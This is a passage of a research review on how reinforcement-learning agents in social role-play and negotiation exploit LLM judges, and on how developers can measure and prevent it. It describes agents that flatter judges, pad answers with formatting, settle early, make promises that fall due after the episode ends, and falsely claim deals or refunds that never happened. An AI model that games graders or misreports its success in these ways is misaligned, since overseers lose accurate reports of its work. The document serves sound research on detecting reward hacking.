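Wang, Tian and colleagues describe how a reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses that mirror a user's views, and how training then amplifies the mirroring. They also describe a harder-to-spot form, in which a model selects arguments that fit the user's beliefs and leaves out the counterevidence without ever saying that it agrees, so counting compliments would not detect it.

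*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) includes a scoring prompt for GPT-5.4 with useful warning signs for open praise. The prompt gives the worst ratings to praise that is out of proportion to what the user did, admires the person with little justification, or replaces necessary criticism. It concerns assistants talking to users, but it adapts easily to a buyer and a seller. The developer can check whether compliments become more frequent during training. The developer can also check whether they depend on what the partner has just said, since an agent that praises an insulting offer as warmly as a generous one has probably learned to praise out of habit.

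SOTOPIA offers only indirect evidence that pleasantness raises goal scores. When Yu and colleagues rewarded an agent for its relationship score alone, it reached a goal score of 7.24 on the hard scenarios, compared with 7.21 for the agent rewarded for the goal. This may be because good relationships help people reach their goals, but the result would be the same if the simulated partner gave in to friendliness or the judge marked a pleasant agent up on everything.

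### Experiments on persuading judges

No published study appears to isolate the effect of flattery on goal scores in social conversations. The closest experiments use other tasks, where researchers can be sure that an answer is wrong before they make it sound more appealing.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect mathematics solutions and asked language models to score them from 0 to 5. In the flattering version, they told the judge that, given its expertise, it would surely recognise the reasoning behind the solution. Across four judges and six sets of problems, flattery raised the average score in 16 of 24 cases, by an average of 1.21% in those 16. Across all 24, the average change was only about a third of one per cent. With GPT-4o as judge, flattery lowered the score on five of the six sets.

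Other kinds of persuasion worked better. Telling the judge that a solution matched reasoning it had previously approved raised scores in 22 cases, by an average of 3.55%. Adding flattery increased the effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. An instruction to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because the persuasive sentence appeared in its explanation. This is relevant to SOTOPIA, whose judge also writes an analysis before giving a score.

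The exact sentences would look absurd in an episode, because a character bargaining over a chair has no reason to address a grader, but a judge can be misled without them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, changing the accompanying explanation but keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the average judgment about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The social equivalent might be an agent that gives a sensible-sounding account of why its approach is working, which wouldn't look like flattery or manipulation.

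Formatting can have a much larger effect than Hwang and colleagues found for flattery. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Jinyan Su (2026) reports that one of 16 training runs for factual question answering accidentally produced a model whose scores jumped. The model had started to write long answers with headings, bullet points, bold type and sections of "key context", many of them invented. GPT-4o supplied the reward for that run and also graded the test, which used questions from a different collection. It marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeat gradings gave almost the same result, so random grading error doesn't explain the gap.

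Su then had GPT-4o restructure the answers of unaffected models in a similar style without changing their content. The share marked correct on the test questions rose by 11 to 12 percentage points, from 5.3% to 17.3% for the untrained model. The affected model, which already wrote in this style, gained slightly less on the test questions and lost 4 points on questions like those it had trained on.

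This is the shortened-transcript test in reverse, and it has the same weakness, since a model that rewrites an answer may add something correct. Su does not report how many restructured answers contained the reference answer. The original gap between 31.3% and 6.7% is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the rewriting. Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line question about whether two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. Only one run in 16 was affected before the change, so this is weak evidence that the shorter prompt fixed it.

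### Rewards based on a simulated user's feelings

In training for empathy, the reward sometimes comes from the conversation partner. *RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after each reply. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward. The paper presents this as protection against reward hacking, since the scores are deterministic and easier to interpret than a learned reward model's. But a deterministic score can still fail to match how people would feel. If the simulated user's score rises whenever the agent praises it, training rewards flattery directly, and checking the conversation with the same simulated user will only reproduce the high score.

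*Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for sounding human to its reward for empathy. The added reward might discourage the stilted affirmations that Gandhi and colleagues saw, but it seems less likely to discourage skilful flattery, since people use that too.

Reactions from real users don't solve the problem on their own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model optimised for users' "love" reactions. Under the strongest optimisation, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Because the exploit was a short, warm phrase, a developer who watched only for longer messages would have missed it. The paper suggests pursuing "love" only where a separate helpfulness score is also high, because when the two scores are blended,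 a high "love" score can make up for low helpfulness.

Another proposal penalises emotional mirroring. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) would subtract

$$0.1 \times \max(0,\ \text{similarity} - 0.3)$$

from the reward, where the similarity is between the emotional tone of the user's message and that of the reply. A similarity of 0.8 would cost 0.05. The paper offers these values as a theoretical starting point. For social goals the measure seems badly aimed. It would penalise an agent for responding sadly to a grieving friend, and it would let through cheerful compliments to an annoyed seller, because their tones differ.

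### Testing for flattery directly

A developer can run the missing experiment on a modest scale. It needs three versions of each finished transcript: the original, one with praise for the partner added to the agent's turns, and one with neutral sentences of the same length in the same places. The partner's replies and the outcome stay as they were. The difference between the praise and neutral versions measures the judge's response to flattery, and the difference between the neutral version and the original measures its response to length. A higher relationship score for the praise may be reasonable. A higher goal score is not, at least when the goal is a price. (When the goal is to comfort a friend, kind words are part of the task, and people have to decide whether the added ones would have helped.)

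Testing the partner's response requires new conversations. The developer stops an episode just after the added sentence and lets the partner continue from there, several times for each version. Different models, and preferably some people, play the partner. If praise lowers a simulated seller's average price from $90 to $84 but human sellers still average $89, most of the discount comes from the simulator.

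## Early agreement and unsupported claims of success

Padding and flattery can raise an agent's score without changing the outcome. An agent can also score higher because the judge overrates the outcome itself, which can happen when the agent accepts a poorer outcome that the judge rates generously or announces one that never happened.

### Why settling early can pay

In the chair sale, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90. Suppose the judge gives each of them a 7 if they settle at $85, although neither reaches its target. If the buyer insists on $80, there is a 50% chance that the seller agrees and the buyer scores 10, and a 50% chance that the seller refuses to sell and the buyer scores 0. Insisting therefore averages 5 points, and it would beat the 7 from settling only if the seller agreed more than 70% of the time.

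Because of this difference, GRPO trains the model towards settling. If two replies in a group lead to settling and two to insisting, one of them successfully, the rewards are 7, 7, 10 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.27, 0.27, 1.09 and −1.63. The reply that leads to successful insisting is reinforced most, but the average advantage is −0.27 for insisting, compared with 0.27 for settling.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much the developer values an $85 chair. If that outcome deserves a 7 out of 10, the agent has learned sensible caution. If it deserves only a 4, insisting is the better strategy, and the judge's partial credit wrongly makes early agreement score higher.

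The invented 7 is plausible. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a format in which a language model speaks by calling a tool and receives its partner's replies as the tool's results. In one of SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, the agent tries to buy an item for about $14. In ten episodes with the new format, the agent opened below $14 but paid between $14.50 and $16, and its goal scores averaged 8.0 with one model and 8.2 with the other. In two episodes of ordinary conversation, it also opened low but left without a deal, and it scored 3. If reaching the target earns 10, an agent that can settle for an 8 should hold out for the target and risk a 3 only when it expects to succeed more than 71% of the time. The judge deducted little here for paying more than the target, but twelve episodes of one hand-picked scenario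 are too few to establish how generous it is in general.

Some language models tend to compromise even without such a reward. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes negotiating agents that defaulted to an even split because it "sounds fair". Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that when two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to propose that each choose a few songs, whereas people tended to hold out for what they wanted. Holding out seems to have done people little harm. On the hard tasks, they had higher goal scores than GPT-4 and similar relationship scores (0.60 when they played with GPT-4, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4 itself).

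Even when compromise earns partial credit, a skilled bargainer can succeed often enough to score higher by persisting. An agent early in training may not be that skilled. It could learn to settle before it bargains well enough to score higher by persisting, and then get little further practice at it.

### Compromise when one model plays both roles

The pull towards the middle may be stronger in self-play, where one model plays both characters. Suppose a sale at $80 gives the buyer a 10 and the seller a 3, and no sale gives both a 0. If the buyer insists on $80 and succeeds half the time, the buyer averages 5 and the seller 1.5, whereas settling at $85 gives each of them a 7. Both characters' rewards update the same model, so training reinforces settling from both sides. This effect is limited because each character's reward still depends only on its own score. If the seller starts giving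 in more than 70% of the time, the buyer again averages more by insisting than by settling.

Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with at most five turns per participant, and then had it talk to the untrained model in 100 conversations. GPT-5 was the judge in both training and testing. It scored SOTOPIA's own dimensions and five more specific skills not listed in the reward, including persuasion and empathy. The gains on these skills were larger than on the original dimensions, most notably in compromise seeking, which Jiang and colleagues define as flexibility and a willingness to find middle ground for partial goal achievement.

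They interpret this as social intelligence that emerged without direct supervision. But they also note that when goals conflict, the model seeks partial fulfilment, for which the judge gives higher partial scores. If so, the reward encouraged compromise, even though no scoring dimension was named after it. The five-turn limit may have added to the effect by leaving little time to find out whether the other side would give way.

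One of their examples shows how hard it can be to value a compromise. A seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples meets a buyer who wants to pay $1.50. The seller offers $1.80 with free delivery for a bulk order. This could be an excellent deal or a loss, depending on the order size and delivery cost, but the seller specifies neither.

In another example, Alex wants fried chicken tonight, and Sam is trying to eat healthily. The model, playing Alex, suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar with Sam tomorrow. Alex gets the meal immediately, and Jiang and colleagues note that the promise also earns Sam a higher partial goal score. But the episode ends before then, so Alex loses nothing by breaking the promise, and no judge can tell from the transcript whether Alex would have kept it. Their filter for unnatural or badly formatted turns wouldn't catch this, because the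 promise sounds natural.

Chen and colleagues report a milder version, in which an agent invites a friend on a weekend trip. The invitation failed in every format they tried, but the tool-call format still raised the inviting agent's goal score. With that format, more episodes produced concrete plans for a later trip together (13 of 15 compared with 6 of 15 for one model, and 9 compared with 6 for the other). The judge presumably gave credit for these plans. Some credit is reasonable, since agreeing on a later trip is a better result than a flat refusal, but the agent's goal was to get the friend to come this weekend.

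A developer can test promises by running a second episode, set a day later with the same characters, in which Sam asks about the salad bar. It takes less work to tell the judge to give no credit for anything due after the episode ends, but this also penalises promises that a sincere person would make and keep.

Compromise is often good social conduct. If two neighbours share a garden and one wants sun for her tomatoes while the other wants to keep her squash, most people would probably want them to agree on a plan that leaves room for both plants. A buyer who hoped to pay $80 for the chair but was willing to pay more may also be glad to get it for $85. Settling is a fault when the agent hasn't found out whether it could do better. To check for this, the developer can return to the point just before the agent offered $85, have it ask for $80 once more, and generate the seller's response several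 times. If the seller usually accepts, the agent settled too early, but if the seller usually walks away, $85 was a good result.

### Agreement with the partner's solution

An agent can also agree early to an outcome it did nothing to bring about, as the untrained Ethan did in the board-game episode from *SocialRL*. Wang and colleagues attribute his score of 0 to Benjamin solving the problem himself, and they add that Ethan's first reply, "Sure, take your time," took the pressure off. With the trained Ethan, Benjamin later kept to the agreed time limit and asked for reminders. Both versions of Ethan improved the relationship equally (+0.6), so being nicer does not explain the difference in their goal scores.

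The judge's instructions do not mention causation, but an agent fails under them if it never brings the goal up. Ethan's goal also required him to explain the group's need for faster play and propose a solution, and the untrained Ethan did neither. Developers who want to discourage passive agreement could therefore state in the goal what the agent must contribute, rather than rely on the judge to check whose idea it was.

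Other judges have rewarded passive agreement. *The judge gets flattered first*, a blog post by johnsonjamesk, describes a training simulation in which a person plays a customer success manager and a language model plays a client about to leave. In one transcript, the client named the problem and asked for a credit and a written repair plan, and the manager just agreed. The judge scored this manager almost as highly as one who had worked on the problem. Explicitly telling the judge to use the client's turns only to gauge difficulty nearly eliminated the mistake on a test set built for it, though the post gives no figures.

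The post also proposes a test in which the judge scores the transcript again after the helpful hints are removed from the partner's turns and the candidate's turns are left unchanged. If the score changes, the post concludes that the judge was scoring the partner. This rule is too strict, because a higher score may be correct when the candidate gives a good answer that nobody supplied. A lower score is more suspicious, provided that the candidate's replies still make sense in the altered conversation.

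Wang and colleagues list over-compromise among the remaining limitations of *SocialRL*, despite its strict goal scoring. The judge marks each goal only as met or not met, so a buyer who settles at $85 when the goal is $80 should get no reward for the goal. The model may already have over-compromised before training, or the separate rewards for individual turns, some of which concern the relationship, may have reinforced it.

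### Claims that the partner never confirmed

An agent can also claim success it hasn't achieved, like the buyer who thanks the seller for an $80 sale that never took place. Similarly, an agent trying to persuade a friend might say it is glad the friend now agrees, when the friend has said only "maybe". The most direct tests of whether judges believe such claims come from web and tool tasks, where a screenshot or database shows what happened.

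*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents used tools to change bookings, orders and accounts. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures its last message claimed a success that the database contradicted, such as a refund that no one had issued. Advani then gave five judge models a balanced sample of conversations and asked, under five sets of instructions, whether the agent had completed the task.

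The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification or asking them to reason step by step did not help. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, so they were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. Using such a judge as a training reward would therefore favour falsely claiming success over admitting failure.

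A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. But it needs examples with known outcomes, and agents can learn to avoid the wording it detects. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20% to 25% of both classifier and judge verdicts changed.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' written reasoning in web tasks, keeping their actions and the screenshots fixed, to isolate the reasoning's effect on the judge. In one example, the agent chose March 31 as a check-in date instead of March 30, and the rewritten reasoning stated that the system had confirmed the correct date. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success. Across 800 recorded attempts, GPT-4o and another judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failures as successes when the reasoning included invented progress.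 A more confident style alone raised the share by 5 to 10 points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

In role-play, the judge has less evidence than the web judges do, because only the seller's replies can independently confirm what the buyer claims. A judge that gives the buyer's account as much weight as the seller's makes the same mistake as the web judges and has fewer chances to notice it.

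A clear record of the outcome does seem to help. *SocialGym* (2026) used a Qwen model to apply SOTOPIA's seven dimensions to multiplayer games whose transcripts included the results. When two players in a competitive game earned different rewards, the judge gave the more successful player a higher overall score in 92.5% of 15,501 pairs (counting ties as half). But the game itself wrote the results into the transcript, so players could not fake them, and this finding is little evidence of how the judge would treat a false claim.

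The judge may also need to see the claim and the evidence side by side. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave a judge each agent's report on a file review, together with a log of the files the agent had opened. The judge sorted incomplete reviews into false claims, silent omissions and open admissions. For a negotiation, the developer could put the buyer's statements about the deal in one column and everything the seller said about it in another. Without a log, the developer can still fit the judge's written criteria to conversations with known outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this for customer-service conversations in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. The rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but this was a difference of three conversations and could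 easily be luck.

### Comparing the result with the target by rule

For goals with a number in them, a program can replace the judge's opinion of the price. Chen and colleagues did this for a buyer in CraigslistBargain, a set of negotiations over second-hand goods. If $t_b$ and $t_s$ are the buyer's and seller's targets, $m$ is the midpoint between them and $p$ is the agreed price, the buyer's margin is

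$$\frac{m - p}{m - t_b}$$

and an episode without a deal gets 0. For the chair, $m$ is $85. A price of $80 gives a margin of 1, $82 gives 0.6, $85 gives 0, and $90 gives −1. Settling in the middle is worth no more than walking away, which reverses the incentive from the partial-credit example:

| How the buyer is scored | Settles at $85 | Insists on $80, works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with partial credit (0 to 10) | 7 | 5 on average |
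| Yes or no: $80 or less? (0 or 1) | 0 | 0.5 on average |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 on average |

The yes-or-no rule is the simplest, but it scores $82 and $90 the same. If the seller never goes below $82, every reply in a GRPO group gets 0 and the agent learns nothing. The margin would still reward the agent for getting the price from $84 down to $82.

The results of Chen and colleagues also show that reaching a deal is a poor indicator of getting a good price. One DeepSeek model, when it did not reason before replying, reached an agreement in 97% of episodes but met its target price in fewer than 2%. With the tool-call format, it reached an agreement in 95% of episodes and met its target in 16%. A judge that mainly rewarded reaching a deal would have given the first setup a higher score, even though it met its target less often.

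Rules like these can also supply the training reward. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer earns a reward of 1 for pushing the price down to the seller's cost, 0 for spending its whole budget, and a proportional amount for prices in between. The buyer cannot raise this reward by describing a poor deal as a good one.

But a price rule measures only the price. It would give full marks to the buyer who invented a rival dealer, and to one who got $80 by promising to repaint the seller's fence. It doesn't detect a partner that gives in too easily. It also needs a reliable record of the price both sides accepted, and it can't score goals that don't involve a price, such as comforting a friend.

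### Requiring the partner's consent

*PieArena* (2026) obtains that record with a handshake at the end of negotiations between people and language models. Either side can propose to close by sending the terms in a fixed format, and the deal counts only if the other side replies with the same terms. If the terms differ from what the other side understood, it can report a misunderstanding. If the rounds run out without a confirmed deal, both sides fall back on their best alternatives. This would stop the buyer from announcing a sale on the seller's behalf. It would also have addressed the case in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* where an agent added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-proposal.

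In free conversation, the judge can instead look for a line in which the partner agrees, as *SocialRL*'s judge does. This requires giving the partner a chance to answer. A SOTOPIA episode ends as soon as one character leaves, so an agent can claim success and leave before the partner can contradict it. Chen and colleagues' agents ended 74% to 78% of episodes themselves when using the tool-call format, though many of these exits may have followed a real agreement. Giving the partner one more turn after the agent leaves would let it contradict a false claim.

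False claims of success may be less common among failures when the agent's partner can check the facts. In Advani's data, they made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only setting where the customer could check and it differs from the others in other ways too. In a negotiation over a chair, the seller always knows whether it has agreed to sell, but a simulated seller may still go along with a false claim out of politeness. The seller's agreement also doesn't show whether the agent obtained it through pressure or deceit, or whether anyone will keep a promise later.

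### Questioning the partner afterwards

After the episode, the developer can ask the partner privately whether it sold the chair and at what price. For persuasion, it helps to ask the same question before and after the episode, because a friend who already privately intended to see the comedy wasn't persuaded by the agent.

When the goal is a fact, the questions should concern facts rather than satisfaction. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations in which agents used tools. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying conversation was no more likely to be a successful one. A language model judge that saw the task and the tool calls did better. In a larger set of conversations, the agent had failed in 20% of those this judge accepted,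 compared with about 40% overall. The result does not carry over directly to comforting a friend, where the goal is to change how the friend feels.

A simulated partner's answers can also be unreliable. The model playing the seller has the agent's false announcement in its context and may repeat it, much as a judge would. A partner who believed a lie will sincerely confirm that the deal was fair. A model that too readily says "I feel better" during the conversation will probably say so again when asked. For goals that concern feelings, it is therefore safer to ask people rather than models.

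### Setting a minimum acceptable outcome

Wang and colleagues suggest countering over-compromise with a goal floor, a minimum result the agent must reach to get any credit. SOTOPIA's chair buyer has a target of $80 but no stated limit. If the developer adds a limit of $83, the judge gives no credit for settling at $85 but can still give partial credit for $82.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a floor of this kind to train a seller. With a private cost $C$, a public list price $P_{\text{list}}$ and a deal at $P_{\text{deal}} \ge C$, the reward is

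$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P_{\text{deal}} - C}{P_{\text{list}} - C}\right\}$$

and the seller receives a penalty if it proposes or accepts a price below its cost. If the chair cost the seller $70 and the list price is $100, a sale at $85 earns 0.5 and one at $90 earns about 0.67.

A floor only removes credit for results below it. With a limit of $86, the $85 compromise would keep its score of 7 and still earn more reward than insisting on $80, so the agent might learn to settle just inside the limit. Too demanding a floor makes the agent walk away from deals that a sensible person would accept. For goals without a number, someone has to write the minimum in words, such as the friend agreeing to a particular film and evening. The check then depends again on whether the judge reads the friend's "maybe" as a yes.

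## Estimating before training which weakness an agent will exploit

A judge that counts a friend's "maybe" as a yes distorts training only if the agent sometimes claims agreement after a "maybe". Predicting which behaviours training will amplify therefore requires measuring how much the judge overrates each behaviour and how often the untrained agent produces it.

### Changing one feature of a finished transcript

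The most direct way to measure the judge is a paired test. The developer changes one feature of the agent's turns in a finished transcript, leaves the partner's turns and the outcome alone, and has the judge score both versions, as in the earlier tests for padding and praise. To test for false claims, the developer can take an episode in which the seller refused $80 and replace the buyer's last line with one thanking the seller for the chair at $80. The goal score should not rise. Advani ran this kind of test by rewriting honest admissions of failure.

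Some changes in score are noise, so the developer should first score each original several times. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored answers from 1 to 10. Changing the order of the criteria in its rubric moved the score by more than a point on 15.9% of items, compared with 4.0% when it rescored them with nothing changed. A judge that is consistent on identical text can still change its verdict when the wording changes. When choosing the better of two answers, Gemma 3 4B reversed its choice on less than 0.5% of repeats but on 14% to 16% of items after edits that kept the meaning.

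A judge that gave everything a 7 would pass any test in which the score should stay the same, so the tests also need edits that should lower the score. *MAWILE* includes both kinds. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used pairs of responses, one written to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 39.6%, and changed in the wrong direction in the rest. In the chair example, the developer could change the seller's acceptance to a refusal and check that the buyer's goal score drops.

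Someone has to decide which edits should change the judge's score. Extra sentences may contain a new argument that could justify a higher score. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by padding a response with sentences it already contains, so the longer version can't be better.

### When the rewriting changes too much

Language models usually do the editing, and they tend to change more than they were asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews in *RATE*. They planted typos in the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the opening vowel appeared to have lowered it by two points.

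The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, and this version, now without the original's typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect of zero. To test praise, the developer would have a model add compliments to a transcript and then remove them, and compare those two versions. This works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the praise.

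Several reward models seemed to favour length much more when Reber and colleagues simply compared long responses with short ones than when they used double rewriting. Long responses also differ from short ones in other ways, and the simple comparison attributes the effects of those differences to length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare models with people. For each of five features they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Four reward models trained on preference data were much closer to people on sycophancy, although they had other biases. If a reward model supplies the training reward, the developer therefore has to test it separately from the judge.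 (These were single answers to opinionated questions, so the percentages say little about a negotiation.)

Human ratings of both versions also show how much of an increase in the judge's score is deserved. If added praise raises the judge's score by 0.8 points and human ratings by 0.3, the unearned gain is 0.5 points.

### Finding features that raise the score

Paired tests cover only the features someone thought to test. To find others, the developer can fit a model that predicts the judge's scores from simple properties of the text, such as the number of questions, compliments or hedging phrases.

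Eshuijs and colleagues looked for weaknesses before training in the judge that supplied the reward in their advice and political settings. They found replies whose reward was far from what the harm score would suggest, noted which text features those replies shared, and fitted a regression to 15,636 replies. In the political setting, where the harm score measured how far a reply echoed the user's ideology, it explained 65% of the variation in reward. In the therapy setting it explained only 5%, or 24% with the text features added. Cautious phrases such as "before making" lowered the reward in every setting. Asking the user questions raised it in both advice settings.

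Unexpectedly, words like "however" raised the reward even though the simulated political users wanted agreement. Many of the replies stated the opposing view first and then argued for the user's own. A coefficient can therefore suggest which replies to read next, but explaining it requires reading them.

A positive coefficient doesn't prove that the judge is wrong either, since a good question may really help. Where human ratings exist, the developer can instead fit the difference between the judge's score and the human score. In a similar comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

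Eshuijs and colleagues also note that their coefficients describe only the replies their models generated. If an untrained agent almost never makes a false claim, a regression on its transcripts can't estimate how the judge would score one. The developer has to write some false claims and run the paired test on them.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether measuring the judge and the agent together predicts what training will exploit. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The only reward was another model's yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer matched the reference. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as stray symbols or a bare assertion of correctness. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind and calculated an exposure for each:

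$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, which was 256. The propensity $\hat p$ is the share of the starting agent's answers that follow the pattern, estimated from 4,000 samples. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of such answers it accepts, measured on 471 problems. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step for answers that follow the pattern when training begins.

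The untrained agent produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the agent on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. To separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judge's false-positive rate, they rotated these percentages across three versions of the agent. A pattern was then common in one version and rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

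The 36 main runs used seven judges and both hard and easy problems, and included three controls with nothing planted. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 answers every ten steps and counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that followed it had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

They also made ten further runs, for which they recorded predictions in advance. In six of these they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure pointed to one and either propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. In the remaining four, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had found that flaw and fixed it. The table counts how often each measure picked out the pattern that the agent exploited first:

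| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure | Highest false-positive rate | Highest propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs (12) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked (4) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The 12 runs are not fully independent, though, because they began from only three fine-tuned agents.

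A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the agent would exploit it. On hard problems, the agent exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the empty patterns on over 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would appear. In the main runs, it appeared after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 3.3 would take roughly 80 steps. In runs with only two planted patterns, it appeared sooner, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

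Blocking the pattern that had won a main run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the agent then exploited another pattern. Something similar may happen when a developer corrects a graded reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reducing a reward model's preference for length can redirect training towards related features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. The developer should therefore recalculate the exposures after each repair.

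### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

An exposure of 1.92 was enough for the agent to exploit a pattern on the hard problems, but it exploited none on the easy problems, where some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's comparison within each group accounts for much of this. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.62 if the judge accepts two of eight answers, but only about 0.54 if it accepts six. Honest answers to hard problems usually fail, so an exploit that succeeds on one gets a larger advantage. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

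The exploit also has to do better than the agent's usual answers. On easy problems, the judges that were open to exploitation accepted 61% to 67% of all answers. A pattern they accept 60% of the time does slightly worse than average there, and training discourages it. On hard problems, where they accepted about 20%, the same pattern does far better than average. Lyu and colleagues put this into a second score,

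$$\hat p \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the starting agent's answers that the judge accepts. This score named the same first pattern as exposure in all 18 of the main and two-pattern runs with exploitation, and it was better at recognising patterns that would never spread. (The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.)

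For a social agent, a hard problem is a goal it rarely reaches honestly, such as getting an $80 price from a seller who almost never goes below $90. If the same reasoning holds, false claims should become common first in such scenarios, and an average over all scenarios could hide the increase.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting agent, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In six runs, another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

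If the judge accepts the first pattern 60% of the time, the average acceptance rate is close to 60% once that pattern fills most of a group, and the pattern has little advantage left. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time would still have an advantage, provided the agent still produces it. In one run, the agent had stopped producing the pattern with the higher acceptance rate, and the first pattern remained dominant. A developer who wants to predict the next exploit therefore has to sample the current agent again, and should pay most attention to the remaining behaviours that the judge accepts most often.

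### From yes-or-no verdicts to social scores

A social example is simplest if the judge only decides whether the agent reached its goal. Suppose each training step contains 256 replies. The untrained buyer falsely claims agreement in 2% of them, and the judge accepts 60% of these claims. It flatters the seller in 20%, and the flattery wins an undeserved pass 5% of the time. The rates are invented:

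$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.60 \approx 3.1 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 \approx 2.6$$

False claims rank first by exposure, although flattery is ten times as common. Their lead is narrow, since flattery would rank first if the true rate of false claims were 1.6%. A sample of 200 replies would contain about four false claims, give or take two, which is too few to tell which ranks first. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 80, give or take nine.

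The result also depends on the agent. In Advani's data, false claims of success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of a Qwen reasoning model. If the two failed equally often, the Qwen model would give the same judge about six times as many chances to reward a false claim.

Goal scores in SOTOPIA run from 0 to 10, so the estimate can use the average unearned gain from the paired test in place of a false-positive rate. Suppose a false claim gains 4 points and occurs in 2% of replies, while padding gains 0.3 points and occurs in 40%. Multiplying as before gives 20.5 unearned points per step for false claims and 30.7 for padding.

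But GRPO subtracts the group's average score, and a common behaviour raises that average. If padding is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, padded replies keep only 60% of their bonus, because the average already includes the other 40%. False claims keep 98%. The totals become about 20.1 for false claims and 18.4 for padding, which puts false claims ahead and reverses the earlier order. A compliment that appears in every reply gets undeserved points each time but has no effect on training.

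Nobody has tested this extension. It could fail because an empty mathematics answer replaces an honest attempt, whereas an agent can give a compliment and still make an honest attempt.

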